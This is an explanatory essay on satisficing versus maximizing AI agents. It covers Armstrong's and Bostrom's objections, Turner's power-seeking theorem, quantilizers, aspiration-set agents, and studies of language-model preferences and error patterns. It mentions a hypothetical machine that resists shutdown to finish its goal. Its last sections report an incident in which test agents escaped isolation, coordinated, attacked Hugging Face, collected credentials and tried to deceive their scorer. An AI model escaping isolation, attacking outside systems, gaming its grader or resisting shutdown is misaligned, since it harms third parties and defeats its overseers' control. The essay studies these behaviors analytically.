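In 2015 Armstrong decided that the more serious problem was that nobody had defined what a satisficer would do. Suppose its target is an expected half a paperclip, and it can make a whole one by pressing a button. It could meet the target by just pressing the button, by writing an enormous Harry Potter story and then pressing it, or by turning itself into a maximizer of almost anything that would still press it. Nothing in the definition requires a satisficer to do only the least that is necessary, although people imagine that it will.

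This is a better objection than the one in his first post because it doesn't depend on the satisficer having any reason to rewrite itself. Simon had a partial answer. His agent takes the first satisfactory option it finds, so its behavior is well defined if one knows the order in which it searches, but in 1955 he had no theory of that order.

### Ten paperclips and an endless count

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered an AI with a goal it could finish. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a summary written for an online reading group in 2014, his example was an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it has a reason to keep recounting them, like the machine that had to maximize its chance of having 100 screws.

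Since the agent cares about nothing else, even a tiny gain in certainty is worth any amount of effort. Bostrom worried mainly about how much the agent might use up. It could turn a great deal of matter into better cameras and computers for checking paperclips, a failure he called "infrastructure profusion".

An obvious repair is to penalize the agent for counting. Suppose a finished set of ten has a utility of 1, each recount carries a penalty of 0.001, and the agent is 99 percent sure after its first count. If each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the agent recounts once, for a gain of 0.009, and then stops, because the next recount would gain only 0.0009, less than the penalty. But the designer has to penalize the use of every resource, or the agent will keep checking its paperclips with those that carry no penalty. Members of the reading group suggested limiting its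 energy, its computing time and the area in which it could act. One of them added that Bostrom had discussed similar limits at length and still thought such an agent would be extremely difficult to constrain.

Another member brought up Simon, writing that people satisfice and that a sensibly designed mind would not combine all its concerns into a single objective either. An investor building a portfolio, for example, screens out the worst investments before thinking hard about the rest. Someone replied that human minds are messy products of natural selection, and that a programmer writing a mind from scratch could simply give it one utility function. This shows at most that one could build such a mind. The commenter had asked whether it would be a sensible design, which is closer to what Simon cared about.

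### Satisficers and power

In 2021, Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, made a different argument that doesn't require the satisficer to rewrite itself or check anything. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) develops this argument into a general theorem and illustrates the theorem with the video game *Pac-Man*.

Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders. A maximizer goes right in the other four, only because more outcomes lie on that side. Turner and Tadepalli count going right as seeking power because it keeps Pac-Man's options open.

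Turner's satisficer chooses at random among the outcomes that reach its standard. With a standard of 4, it accepts the outcomes worth 10 and 5. In the four orders where death is worth 10 or 5, it chooses death half the time, and in the other two it never does. Across all six orders, it chooses death an average of one time in three, as often as the maximizer does.

This result depends on *retargetability*. Roughly, a way of deciding is retargetable if, whenever it leads to death, swapping the utilities can make it lead to a fruit instead. A program that always goes left is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It does apply to a program that ignores utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random, so the theorem is about how many outcomes each choice leaves open. Picking *outcomes* at random differs from picking *moves* at random, because a Pac-Man who moved at random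 would soon run into a ghost, whereas one who had picked a distant outcome at random would have to survive to reach it.

The result depends on how the satisficer chooses among acceptable options. Suppose a robot can finish a job with the tools it has, or acquire more tools and finish it in one of two other ways. The three ways of finishing again have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in any order. The table compares Turner's satisficer with one that first considers the plan that uses its existing tools and takes the first acceptable plan it finds.

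| How the robot decides | Orders in which it uses only its own tools, on average |
|---|---|
| Takes the best plan | 2 in 6 |
| Picks any plan worth at least 4 at random | 2 in 6 |
| Takes the first plan worth at least 4 | 4 in 6 |
| Takes the first plan worth at least 7 | 2 in 6 |

When the standard is low and the search starts close at hand, the tendency to seek power is reversed. A standard of 7 restores it, because only the best plan is then good enough. Simon's satisficer may therefore be less inclined to seek power than Turner's, but only if it starts with modest plans and often finds one that meets its standard. The theorem also gives equal weight to every ordering of utilities. Designers would not choose a utility function at random, though they may not know which outcomes their choice will favor.

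Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the last supports a prediction of catastrophe, and avoiding a ghost falls far short of disempowering humanity. A satisficer's standard might limit how much power it needs, but it could still use extreme methods to meet a modest goal. If a machine needs nine paperclips and people plan to switch it off after the eighth, it has a reason to stop them.

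### Three kinds of satisficer

Writers in this debate use "satisficer" for at least three kinds of agent. Armstrong's agent is content with a certain level of expected utility. Some of his commenters meant an agent that maximizes a capped utility, so that, for example, paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing. Simon's agent takes the first option that passes a test and need not have a utility function.

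A commenter on Armstrong's post explained the difference between the first two with a gamble that has a tiny chance of producing an astronomical number of paperclips. The table uses smaller numbers. In the last column, a plan passes if it has at least a 95 percent chance of producing nine paperclips. Simon proposed this kind of test in 1953.

| Plan | Content with an expected 9 | Maximizes utility capped at 9 | Simon's test |
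|---|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | Accepts (9) | Chooses this (9) | Passes |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000, otherwise none | Accepts (10) | Ranks last (0.009) | Fails |
| 99 percent chance of 9, otherwise none | Rejects (8.91) | Ranks second (8.91) | Passes |

Armstrong's satisficer accepts a plan that will almost certainly produce nothing and rejects one that is nearly sure to work. The capped maximizer chooses sensibly here because it prefers the plan more likely to succeed, but that preference also gives it Bostrom's problem. It prefers a 100 percent chance of success to a 99 percent chance, so it will keep looking for certainty. Armstrong noticed this in 2011 and proposed his satisficer as a way to avoid the endless counting.

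| Objection | Content with an expected 9 | Maximizes utility capped at 9 | Simon's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may become a maximizer | Yes, and sometimes it has to | It already is one | Only if such a plan passes and it finds that plan first |
| It may check forever | No | Yes, unless checking costs enough | No, if the test allows some doubt |
| It tends to seek power | Yes, if it picks acceptable plans at random | Yes | It depends on the order of search |

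The last "no" in the middle row doesn't hold for Simon's 1955 rule, which allows no unsatisfactory outcome. A machine that followed the rule literally and never lowered its standard would reject any count that might be wrong.

A critic compared Armstrong's satisficer to an honest man modeled as someone who wants as much money as possible but obeys the law, and who can stop the law from applying to him whenever he likes. Armstrong eventually replied in the comments that they disagreed only about words, since satisficers by his definition tend to become maximizers and satisficers by the critic's definition already are. Neither definition covers Simon's agent. In Armstrong's model, the utility function still ranks ten paperclips above nine, and satisficing is a restraint that the agent may be able to remove. In Simon's model with two payoffs, nine and ten are both satisfactory, so the agent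 would not prefer ten even without a restraint.

The design still does not guarantee that his agent is safe. If "build a maximizer and let it make nine paperclips" passes the test and comes up early in the search, the agent will do it. A commenter warned that the maximizer might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer's goal was met. The designer could write a test that rules out such helpers, but Armstrong thought that would be very tricky.

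Another commenter argued that an agent with several standards to meet couldn't safely become a maximizer, because maximizing one thing might ruin another. Armstrong replied that one can always combine the standards into a single one, which requires the smallest amount by which a plan exceeds any of its minimums to be at least zero. If a man wants a salary of at least $6,800 and a climate of at least 5, a job with $7,000 and a climate of 7 exceeds his minimums by 200 and 2. The smaller amount, 2, is above zero, so the job passes.

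This works as a test because only the sign matters. But an agent that rewrote itself to *maximize* the smallest amount would compare dollars with points of climate one for one, which nobody intended. The commenter's better point was that the more things people list, the harder it is for a plan to meet every standard and still wreck something they left off.

In "Agents that don't become maximisers" (2017), Armstrong himself later described agents that have no general reason to become maximizers. Their goal depends on their expected utility, but through a function that neither always rises nor always falls. For example, an agent might aim to get the expected number of paperclips as close to 9 as possible. If a maximizer would make a million, becoming one would take the agent far from its goal.

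An agent that wants the expected number of paperclips to be 9 doesn't satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It considers 0 paperclips and 18 paperclips equally bad, but it considers a coin toss between them perfect because the average is 9. This odd preference shows that an agent can avoid becoming a maximizer and still choose plans that nobody would want.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's "Quantilizers" (2016) proposes a different way to limit optimization. Taylor was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the successor to the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximizer told to make money on the stock market. Its utility function counts only the money, so it would not take into account whether it caused a crash.

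A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under some ordinary way of acting, such as how human traders act. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and one of them is disastrous in a way that the utility function leaves out. A quantilizer with q = 1/10 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 if the disastrous plan is among them and zero otherwise. A maximizer would be certain to choose the disastrous plan if it scored highest.

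The general bound has a short proof. Discarding the lower-ranked plans leaves a fraction q of the original probability, so each remaining plan becomes 1/q times as likely as before. No plan can gain more than that. For any cost that is never negative, then:

expected cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

If careless trading harms the market by an average of $1 a day under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 1/10 causes at most $10 of harm a day on average, even if its designer never identified or measured that harm.

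| Plans kept out of 1,000 | Greatest chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1,000 |
| Best 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Best 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Best one | Certain |

As the table suggests, one can turn a quantilizer gradually from an imitator into a maximizer. A quantilizer also avoids the undefined behavior Armstrong complained about, because the base distribution specifies how the agent chooses among acceptable plans. Rewriting itself as a maximizer may well be one of the top plans, but if that plan has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 1/10 will choose it with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

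The bound's usefulness depends on the base distribution. If a tenth of ordinary plans are harmful, a quantilizer that chooses from the highest-scoring tenth might choose only harmful ones. Even a small multiple of a small risk may be too high, as a 1 percent chance of human extinction would be. Turner's result also applies to quantilizers if the base distribution treats all outcomes alike, so the safety has to come from a distribution that already favors harmless behavior.

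Quantilizers have a more basic difficulty with hard tasks. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, the quantilizer has to choose from roughly the best millionth of plans to have a good chance of finding a cure. Doing so may make a disaster up to a million times more likely. Quantilizing is most useful when plans much better than average are fairly common, so that a moderate q is enough.

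Repetition weakens the bound as well. An agent that takes a 1 percent risk 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster, if the risks are independent. If it quantilizes separately at each step of a plan, a particular sequence of six actions can become 10⁶ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Choosing once among complete plans avoids this, but there are far too many to rank, since even ten steps with ten options each give ten billion plans.

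*Satisficer* lists a 2023 LessWrong question about why quantilizers don't also cut off the top of the range. In the example, an agent could discard the ten highest-scoring plans and pick from the next 90. The risk of picking the disastrous plan would fall to zero if that plan was so extreme that it scored in the top ten, but would rise slightly, to 1 in 90, if it was further down. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether the very highest scores are more likely to come from excellent plans or from scoring mistakes.

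### Agents that aim for a range

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads a project on agents that have no utility function to maximize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), which he co-authored, gives the agent several quantities to track and an *aspiration set*, the set of acceptable values for their expected totals. For instance, a shopper might have to buy ten apples or oranges in any combination and spend no more than €1 on each. Simon's minimums for salary and climate would form an aspiration set, but a set can also include upper limits.

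The agent uses a model of its environment to work out which expected totals it can reach from each situation, and adjusts its target as events unfold. In Sally's game show, for example, she can expect anything from 8.5 paperclips before the toss, if she always takes the first prize after a win, to 9, if she never does. After a win she can get between 9 and 10, and after a loss she gets 8.

If her target is 9, it becomes 10 after a win and 8 after a loss, so she refuses the first prize. If her target is 8.75, halfway along the original range, it becomes 9.5 after a win, halfway along the new range, and she takes the first prize with probability one half. Her average result is 0.5 × 9.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 8.75, which matches her target. She has no reason to rewrite herself as a maximizer, because a maximizer would average 9 and miss the target.

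An agent of this kind usually has many ways to meet its target, whereas a maximizer often has only one best plan. The agent can even pick an action freely and then offset it with another. Suppose its target is 10 apples on average and the action it picks would bring 14. It can pair this with an action that brings 8, taking the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, for an average of 14/3 + 16/3 = 10.

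Dima and colleagues suggest using this freedom to make the agent safer. It could prefer actions that:

- make the total less variable
- stay close to what people or other agents normally do
- avoid situations from which the agent could make its surroundings very unpredictable, whether through a fault or on purpose

They advise against fully optimizing any of these either. Instead, the agent should choose at random, with safer actions given higher probabilities. Like Taylor, they reason that an action chosen at random from many adequate ones is unlikely to be unusually harmful.

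Some safeguard of this sort is essential because the guarantee concerns averages. In an example from Heitzig's project, an agent tasked with restoring the earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet that target exactly by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Dima and colleagues can partly address this by using probabilities of events as the quantities. A designer could require at least a 95 percent chance of delivering a parcel and at most a 1 percent chance of damaging anything, much as Simon had suggested limiting the probability of a bad payoff.

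If the aspiration set has no upper limit, the agent starts out as something like Armstrong's satisficer. But its targets can shrink from step to step, so it may later aim for less than the maximum when an ordinary satisficer would still be willing to maximize.

The guarantee holds only if the agent has a correct model with a finite number of situations, known probabilities and no way to return to an earlier situation. These conditions are realistic for a board game with a move limit but not for running a company. Preliminary experiments suggest that an agent with a single quantity could learn what it needs without a complete model, but it would lose the exact guarantee.

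The method also involves some optimizing. To find Sally's range, the agent must work out the best and worst she could do, although it needn't carry out either strategy. With several quantities, it computes a handful of reference strategies, each of which pushes the quantities as far as possible in some direction. In small artificial environments, the computing effort seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities, but Dima and colleagues could not prove that it always would. A designer worried about machines searching for extreme plans would want to keep that search well away from the part of the machine that acts.

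### A threshold for language models

These proposals are mostly theoretical, but *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tests a related idea on language models. Developers usually want a model's answers to be both helpful and harmless. They commonly score each quality, combine the scores with fixed weights, and push the model toward a high total. The paper's method, SITAlign, instead makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping harmlessness above a threshold. It does this as the model writes, without retraining it.

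The threshold came from a small experiment. A model with seven billion parameters answered each test question 20 times, and a scoring program rated the harmlessness of every answer from −36 to 0. GPT-4 then judged the same answers and found more than 90 percent of those scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so pushing for a higher score seemed to bring little benefit.

At each step, SITAlign considers ten possible tokens and estimates how helpful and harmless the finished answer would be if it chose each one. It then changes the probability of each token, roughly according to this rule:

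new probability ∝ old probability × e^(helpfulness + λ × harmlessness)

λ is zero if the answer would meet the threshold anyway, and rises only as far as necessary. Suppose the threshold is −12 and two tokens are equally likely before scoring. One leads to a helpfulness of 2 and a harmlessness of −14, the other to 1 and −10. With λ at zero, the model would choose the first token 73 percent of the time, for an average harmlessness of about −12.9, which is below the threshold. With λ at 0.25, both tokens have the same score (2 − 3.5 = 1 − 2.5), so the model chooses each half the time and the average is −12.

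SITAlign did better than a leading method with fixed weights in all three tests. On a set of safety questions, GPT-4 rated SITAlign's answers at least as helpful as a baseline's 22.3 percent more often than it did the other method's. In a test that combined helpfulness with a minimum level of humor, the advantage was about 10 percent. The other method scored higher on the qualities that SITAlign only had to keep above a threshold. This is unsurprising because SITAlign gives up extra harmlessness or humor in exchange for helpfulness. The results show that this trade is possible, but whether it is a good one depends on the threshold.

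The threshold applies to an average, so in the example with two tokens, half of the answers are on track to score −14, below the standard the method is supposed to enforce. Even above −12, GPT-4 judged up to a tenth of the answers harmful. GPT-4 also helped set the threshold and then graded the results, so any consistent error in its judgments would affect both. All three tests used models that were small by 2025 standards.

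*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* cites Simon's 1956 paper for the idea that people optimize their main objective and make sure the others are acceptable. But Simon's hungry animal had no main objective to maximize, and it stopped at the first food it saw. SITAlign is closer to the engine depot, where planners maximized value within fixed limits. It keeps the part of the optimizing agent that worried Bostrom and Armstrong, because the model will push the helpfulness score as high as the limits allow even if the score is wrong. The paper leaves open whether thresholds would reduce this over-optimization. One test would be to put a threshold on helpfulness too, and let the model give the first answer that passed.

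## Whether present AI systems behave like optimizers or satisficers

SITAlign specifies which score the model should maximize and which it should only keep above a threshold. Nobody writes such a rule for an ordinary language model, so researchers have to infer its decision rule from what it does.

The most direct test is whether a system stops once it has met a target. Suppose an AI agent has to write a program that runs in under a second, and its first version takes 0.8 seconds. A satisficer submits that version, while an optimizer looks for a faster one unless the search would take too much effort. Continuing past the target is good evidence of optimizing, but stopping is weaker evidence of satisficing, since the agent may have decided that more searching wasn't worth the effort or run out of ideas.

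Researchers can also check whether a system's choices fit a single utility function, as those of an expected-utility maximizer must. A bad fit is more informative than a good one, because a system can fit well without computing utilities, and a satisficer's preferences can also be consistent.

Finally, an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should make much the same mistakes on each attempt. If its mistakes vary between attempts, a single wrong goal probably doesn't explain them.

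### Choices that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness:

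probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance between choices, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x and y have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84 percent of the time.

The larger the model, the better the utilities fitted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three outcomes showed circular preferences, compared with the 25 percent expected from coin tosses. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a Boston museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

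This is strong evidence that the models of early 2025, such as GPT-4o, made consistent choices. But a model that can only answer "A" or "B" cannot answer that it prefers neither, as Simon's job seeker might. Choosing between two given options also requires no search, so even a satisficer can pick the better one. The museum question is a better test because the model has to come up with the options itself. Even then, a famous painting might be both the first one it comes up with and the one with the highest utility.

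In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put similar choices inside ordinary tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. The broad ordering of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which a model would exchange one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated ten lives in one country as equal to one in another, a change of that size would raise the ten to about 25 or lower it to about four.

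The models also compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the study, changed its choices significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, while the smallest, a Llama model with eight billion parameters, did so in 15. This is some evidence against the view that models come to have one stable set of values as they grow, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

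A model writing a video script may be choosing on behalf of an imagined speaker, and so have a different utility function for each task. If so, a utility function that fits its choices in one task tells us little about its choices in the next. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes a similar point about models' judgments in dollars, where even a good fit would hold only for the items and prompts tested.

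### Whether models work for what they choose

If a model tried to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, it should work harder when good work would make those outcomes more likely. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Utilities fitted to some of each model's choices predicted about 94 percent of the rest.

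Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt.

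| First version | Second version | Judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Win funds an outcome the model ranks highly | Win funds one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Prompt urges the model to do well | No such urging | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Win funds something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The percentages exclude ties, and the first row's is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since they did when urged, but the outcomes they had chosen made no detectable difference to how well they wrote. Consequences did make a difference in the last row, where the researchers picked causes that training had probably taught models to avoid.

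The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and they might pursue a favored outcome in some other setting. Still, the result shows that we can't assume a model tries to bring about the outcomes it favors just because it ranks outcomes consistently. An argument about dangerous optimizers needs that assumption. The result isn't evidence of satisficing either, because the models had no standard to meet.

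### Systematic and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
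| 100 and 120 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

They called the share in the last column "error-incoherence". They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety.

The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But the pattern also appeared within single questions, where errors were more scattered in the longer half of a model's answers than in the shorter half, although accuracy was similar. In larger Qwen3 models, errors were less scattered on easy questions but tended to be more scattered on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

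Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they measure the share of error due to variance, which can rise even as a model improves. If bias² falls from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10, total error falls from 100 to 20, but variance's share rises from 20 to 50 percent. The remaining systematic errors could still be the dangerous ones.

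The measure also compares a model's answers with the right answer on a test, not with any goal of the model's own. It can't identify a satisficer, because one that examined its options in random order would give different answers each time, all good enough, while most of these tests accept only one answer. Developers have since replaced the frontier models in the study, and the comparison by size covers only one model family, with models of at most 32 billion parameters.

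### Goals that a system can overshoot

A maximizer and a satisficer behave very differently when too much is as bad as too little. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four tasks of this general kind, with ten trials of 100 steps for each. In one task, the model had to keep a randomly drifting level near its target, and in another it had to do this for two levels at once. In the third, it had to harvest a resource without exhausting it. In the last, it had to divide its effort between two goods, each of which was worth less the more of it the model had. The model learned its reward after every step.

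Both models did well with a single level. With two levels, they often began well and then drove one far too high. In one trial, GPT-4o mini raised a level by 15 at step 31, then by 20 and by 25. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the level was 10,984 above its target. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to balance two goods, it divided its effort between them for ten steps and then put all of it into one for the remaining 90.

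Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimizer. But the rewards in the first trial fell as the level moved away from its target, so GPT-4o mini was not maximizing its reward, even if it was maximizing something else. A simpler explanation, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider, is that the model copied its own recent actions. Given 15, 20 and 25, a language model would probably continue with 30. Hiding the earlier actions would test this, because a model that was copying them would lose the pattern, while a maximizer would keep raising the level.

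The examples show that runaway behavior happens, but the paper gives no overall failure rate. Some trials went well to the end, and a hint about balancing the two goods helped considerably. Both models were small and are now several generations old.

### Stopping too early and too late

In *SimulCost* (2026), AI agents chose settings for physics simulations, and every attempt added to their total cost. A simulation was good enough once it had converged, meaning that finer settings would barely change the result. Some agents behaved like maximizers that ignored the cost of searching. They reached convergence early but kept looking for the "optimal solution", although the instructions had told them that each attempt added to the cost. Others behaved like satisficers with a poor test of what was good enough. They stopped as soon as the simulation converged, ignoring signs that something was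 wrong or that lower-cost settings existed.

Agents also make both kinds of mistake in longer work. *BixBench3* (2026) tested agents on computational biology tasks the size of a research study. The lowest-scoring attempts stopped too early about 2.0 times as often as attempts overall, and repeated the same failed step about 2.2 times as often. Of the 65 attempts in the highest-scoring group, one stopped too early and none got stuck repeating a failed step. An AI judge assigned these labels, and an unfinished task will naturally score badly, so the figures are better evidence of the agents' competence than of what they were aiming for.

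Limited skill also explains some behavior that looks like settling for good enough. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) compared language models with standard search algorithms on optimization problems and found that the models searched greedily within a small area. This worked when there were many good solutions but failed when the best one was isolated. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) attributes such narrow searching to a lack of skill rather than a preference for familiar options, and reports that giving models an explicit estimate of their uncertainty only partly helped. Unlike a satisficer, which stops searching when it finds an acceptable option, these models might stay in the same small area whether or not they had found one.

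A better test would vary the target and the penalty for searching while keeping the task the same. If an agent stopped sooner when the target was lower, even though there was no penalty for searching further, that would be good evidence of satisficing.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents had to break into practice programs through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organization METR and a Redwood Research employee examined the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95 percent of the agents to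 an unreleased research model and most of the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its programs can't be broken into as specified. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out the data they needed, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained another way, so they kept looking for a way to deceive it. METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its busiest hour.

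| Reason, with more than one allowed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, but they fit the rest of its account, in which the agents mostly tried to pass the test.

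A satisficer would have kept searching too, even though this looks like relentless optimization. Passing is a standard that an agent either meets or doesn't, and these agents thought they hadn't met it. Simon called an organism "persistent" if it widened its search instead of lowering its standard. By coincidence, OpenAI called the research model the "highly-persistent internal model". A persistent satisficer that is given an impossible task and isn't allowed to give up may go to the same lengths as a maximizer.

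The agents also gathered access and credentials, often without a clear idea of how these would help. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts behavior like this, but a satisficer that hasn't yet reached its target has as much reason as a maximizer to collect useful things.

Some behavior is hard to reconcile with each agent maximizing its own score. Several agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances in order to give the others information. One of them wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent used the language of expected utility, but that doesn't show it calculated anything. And an agent that thinks its task is hopeless gives up little by abandoning it.

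Distinguishing optimizers from satisficers would require seeing whether agents stopped once they believed they had passed. METR's evidence can't settle this. It covers only agents that used the message board, and many of the most important ones ended abruptly on July 12, probably because they were shut down from outside. The 700 agents also weren't independent cases, since nearly all were copies of one model reading the same messages. More than 90 percent of those already active on the board joined the attack.

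The incident shows that agents can pursue a common aim for days, so long tasks do not necessarily produce the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues measured.

### The model and its training

METR did not investigate how training had produced this behavior. Training changes a model's internal numbers to raise a score, such as how well it predicts text or how often it completes tasks. This process optimizes the score, at least approximately, whether or not the finished model behaves like an optimizer.

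Training can maximize and still produce a satisficer, as the company did when it tested three programs and kept the most profitable one. This could happen if a model earned one point for writing any program that passed its tests and lost a little for each extra minute of work.

Hägele and colleagues write that language models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act as optimizers. They also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their systematic errors shrank faster than their random errors, or variance, which came to account for most of the remaining error. This was a toy problem, and a model trained by reward might behave differently.

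The way a training score combines several goals could also matter. Suppose a model has ten units of effort to divide between two goals. If its score is the sum of the two amounts, a 10–0 split scores the same as a 5–5 split. If its score is the sum of their square roots, the 5–5 split scores about 4.5 and the 10–0 split about 3.2. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that simple addition during training taught their models to neglect one of two goals, but they did not test this. A test would require training two otherwise identical models, one with each kind of score, and giving both the same tasks.
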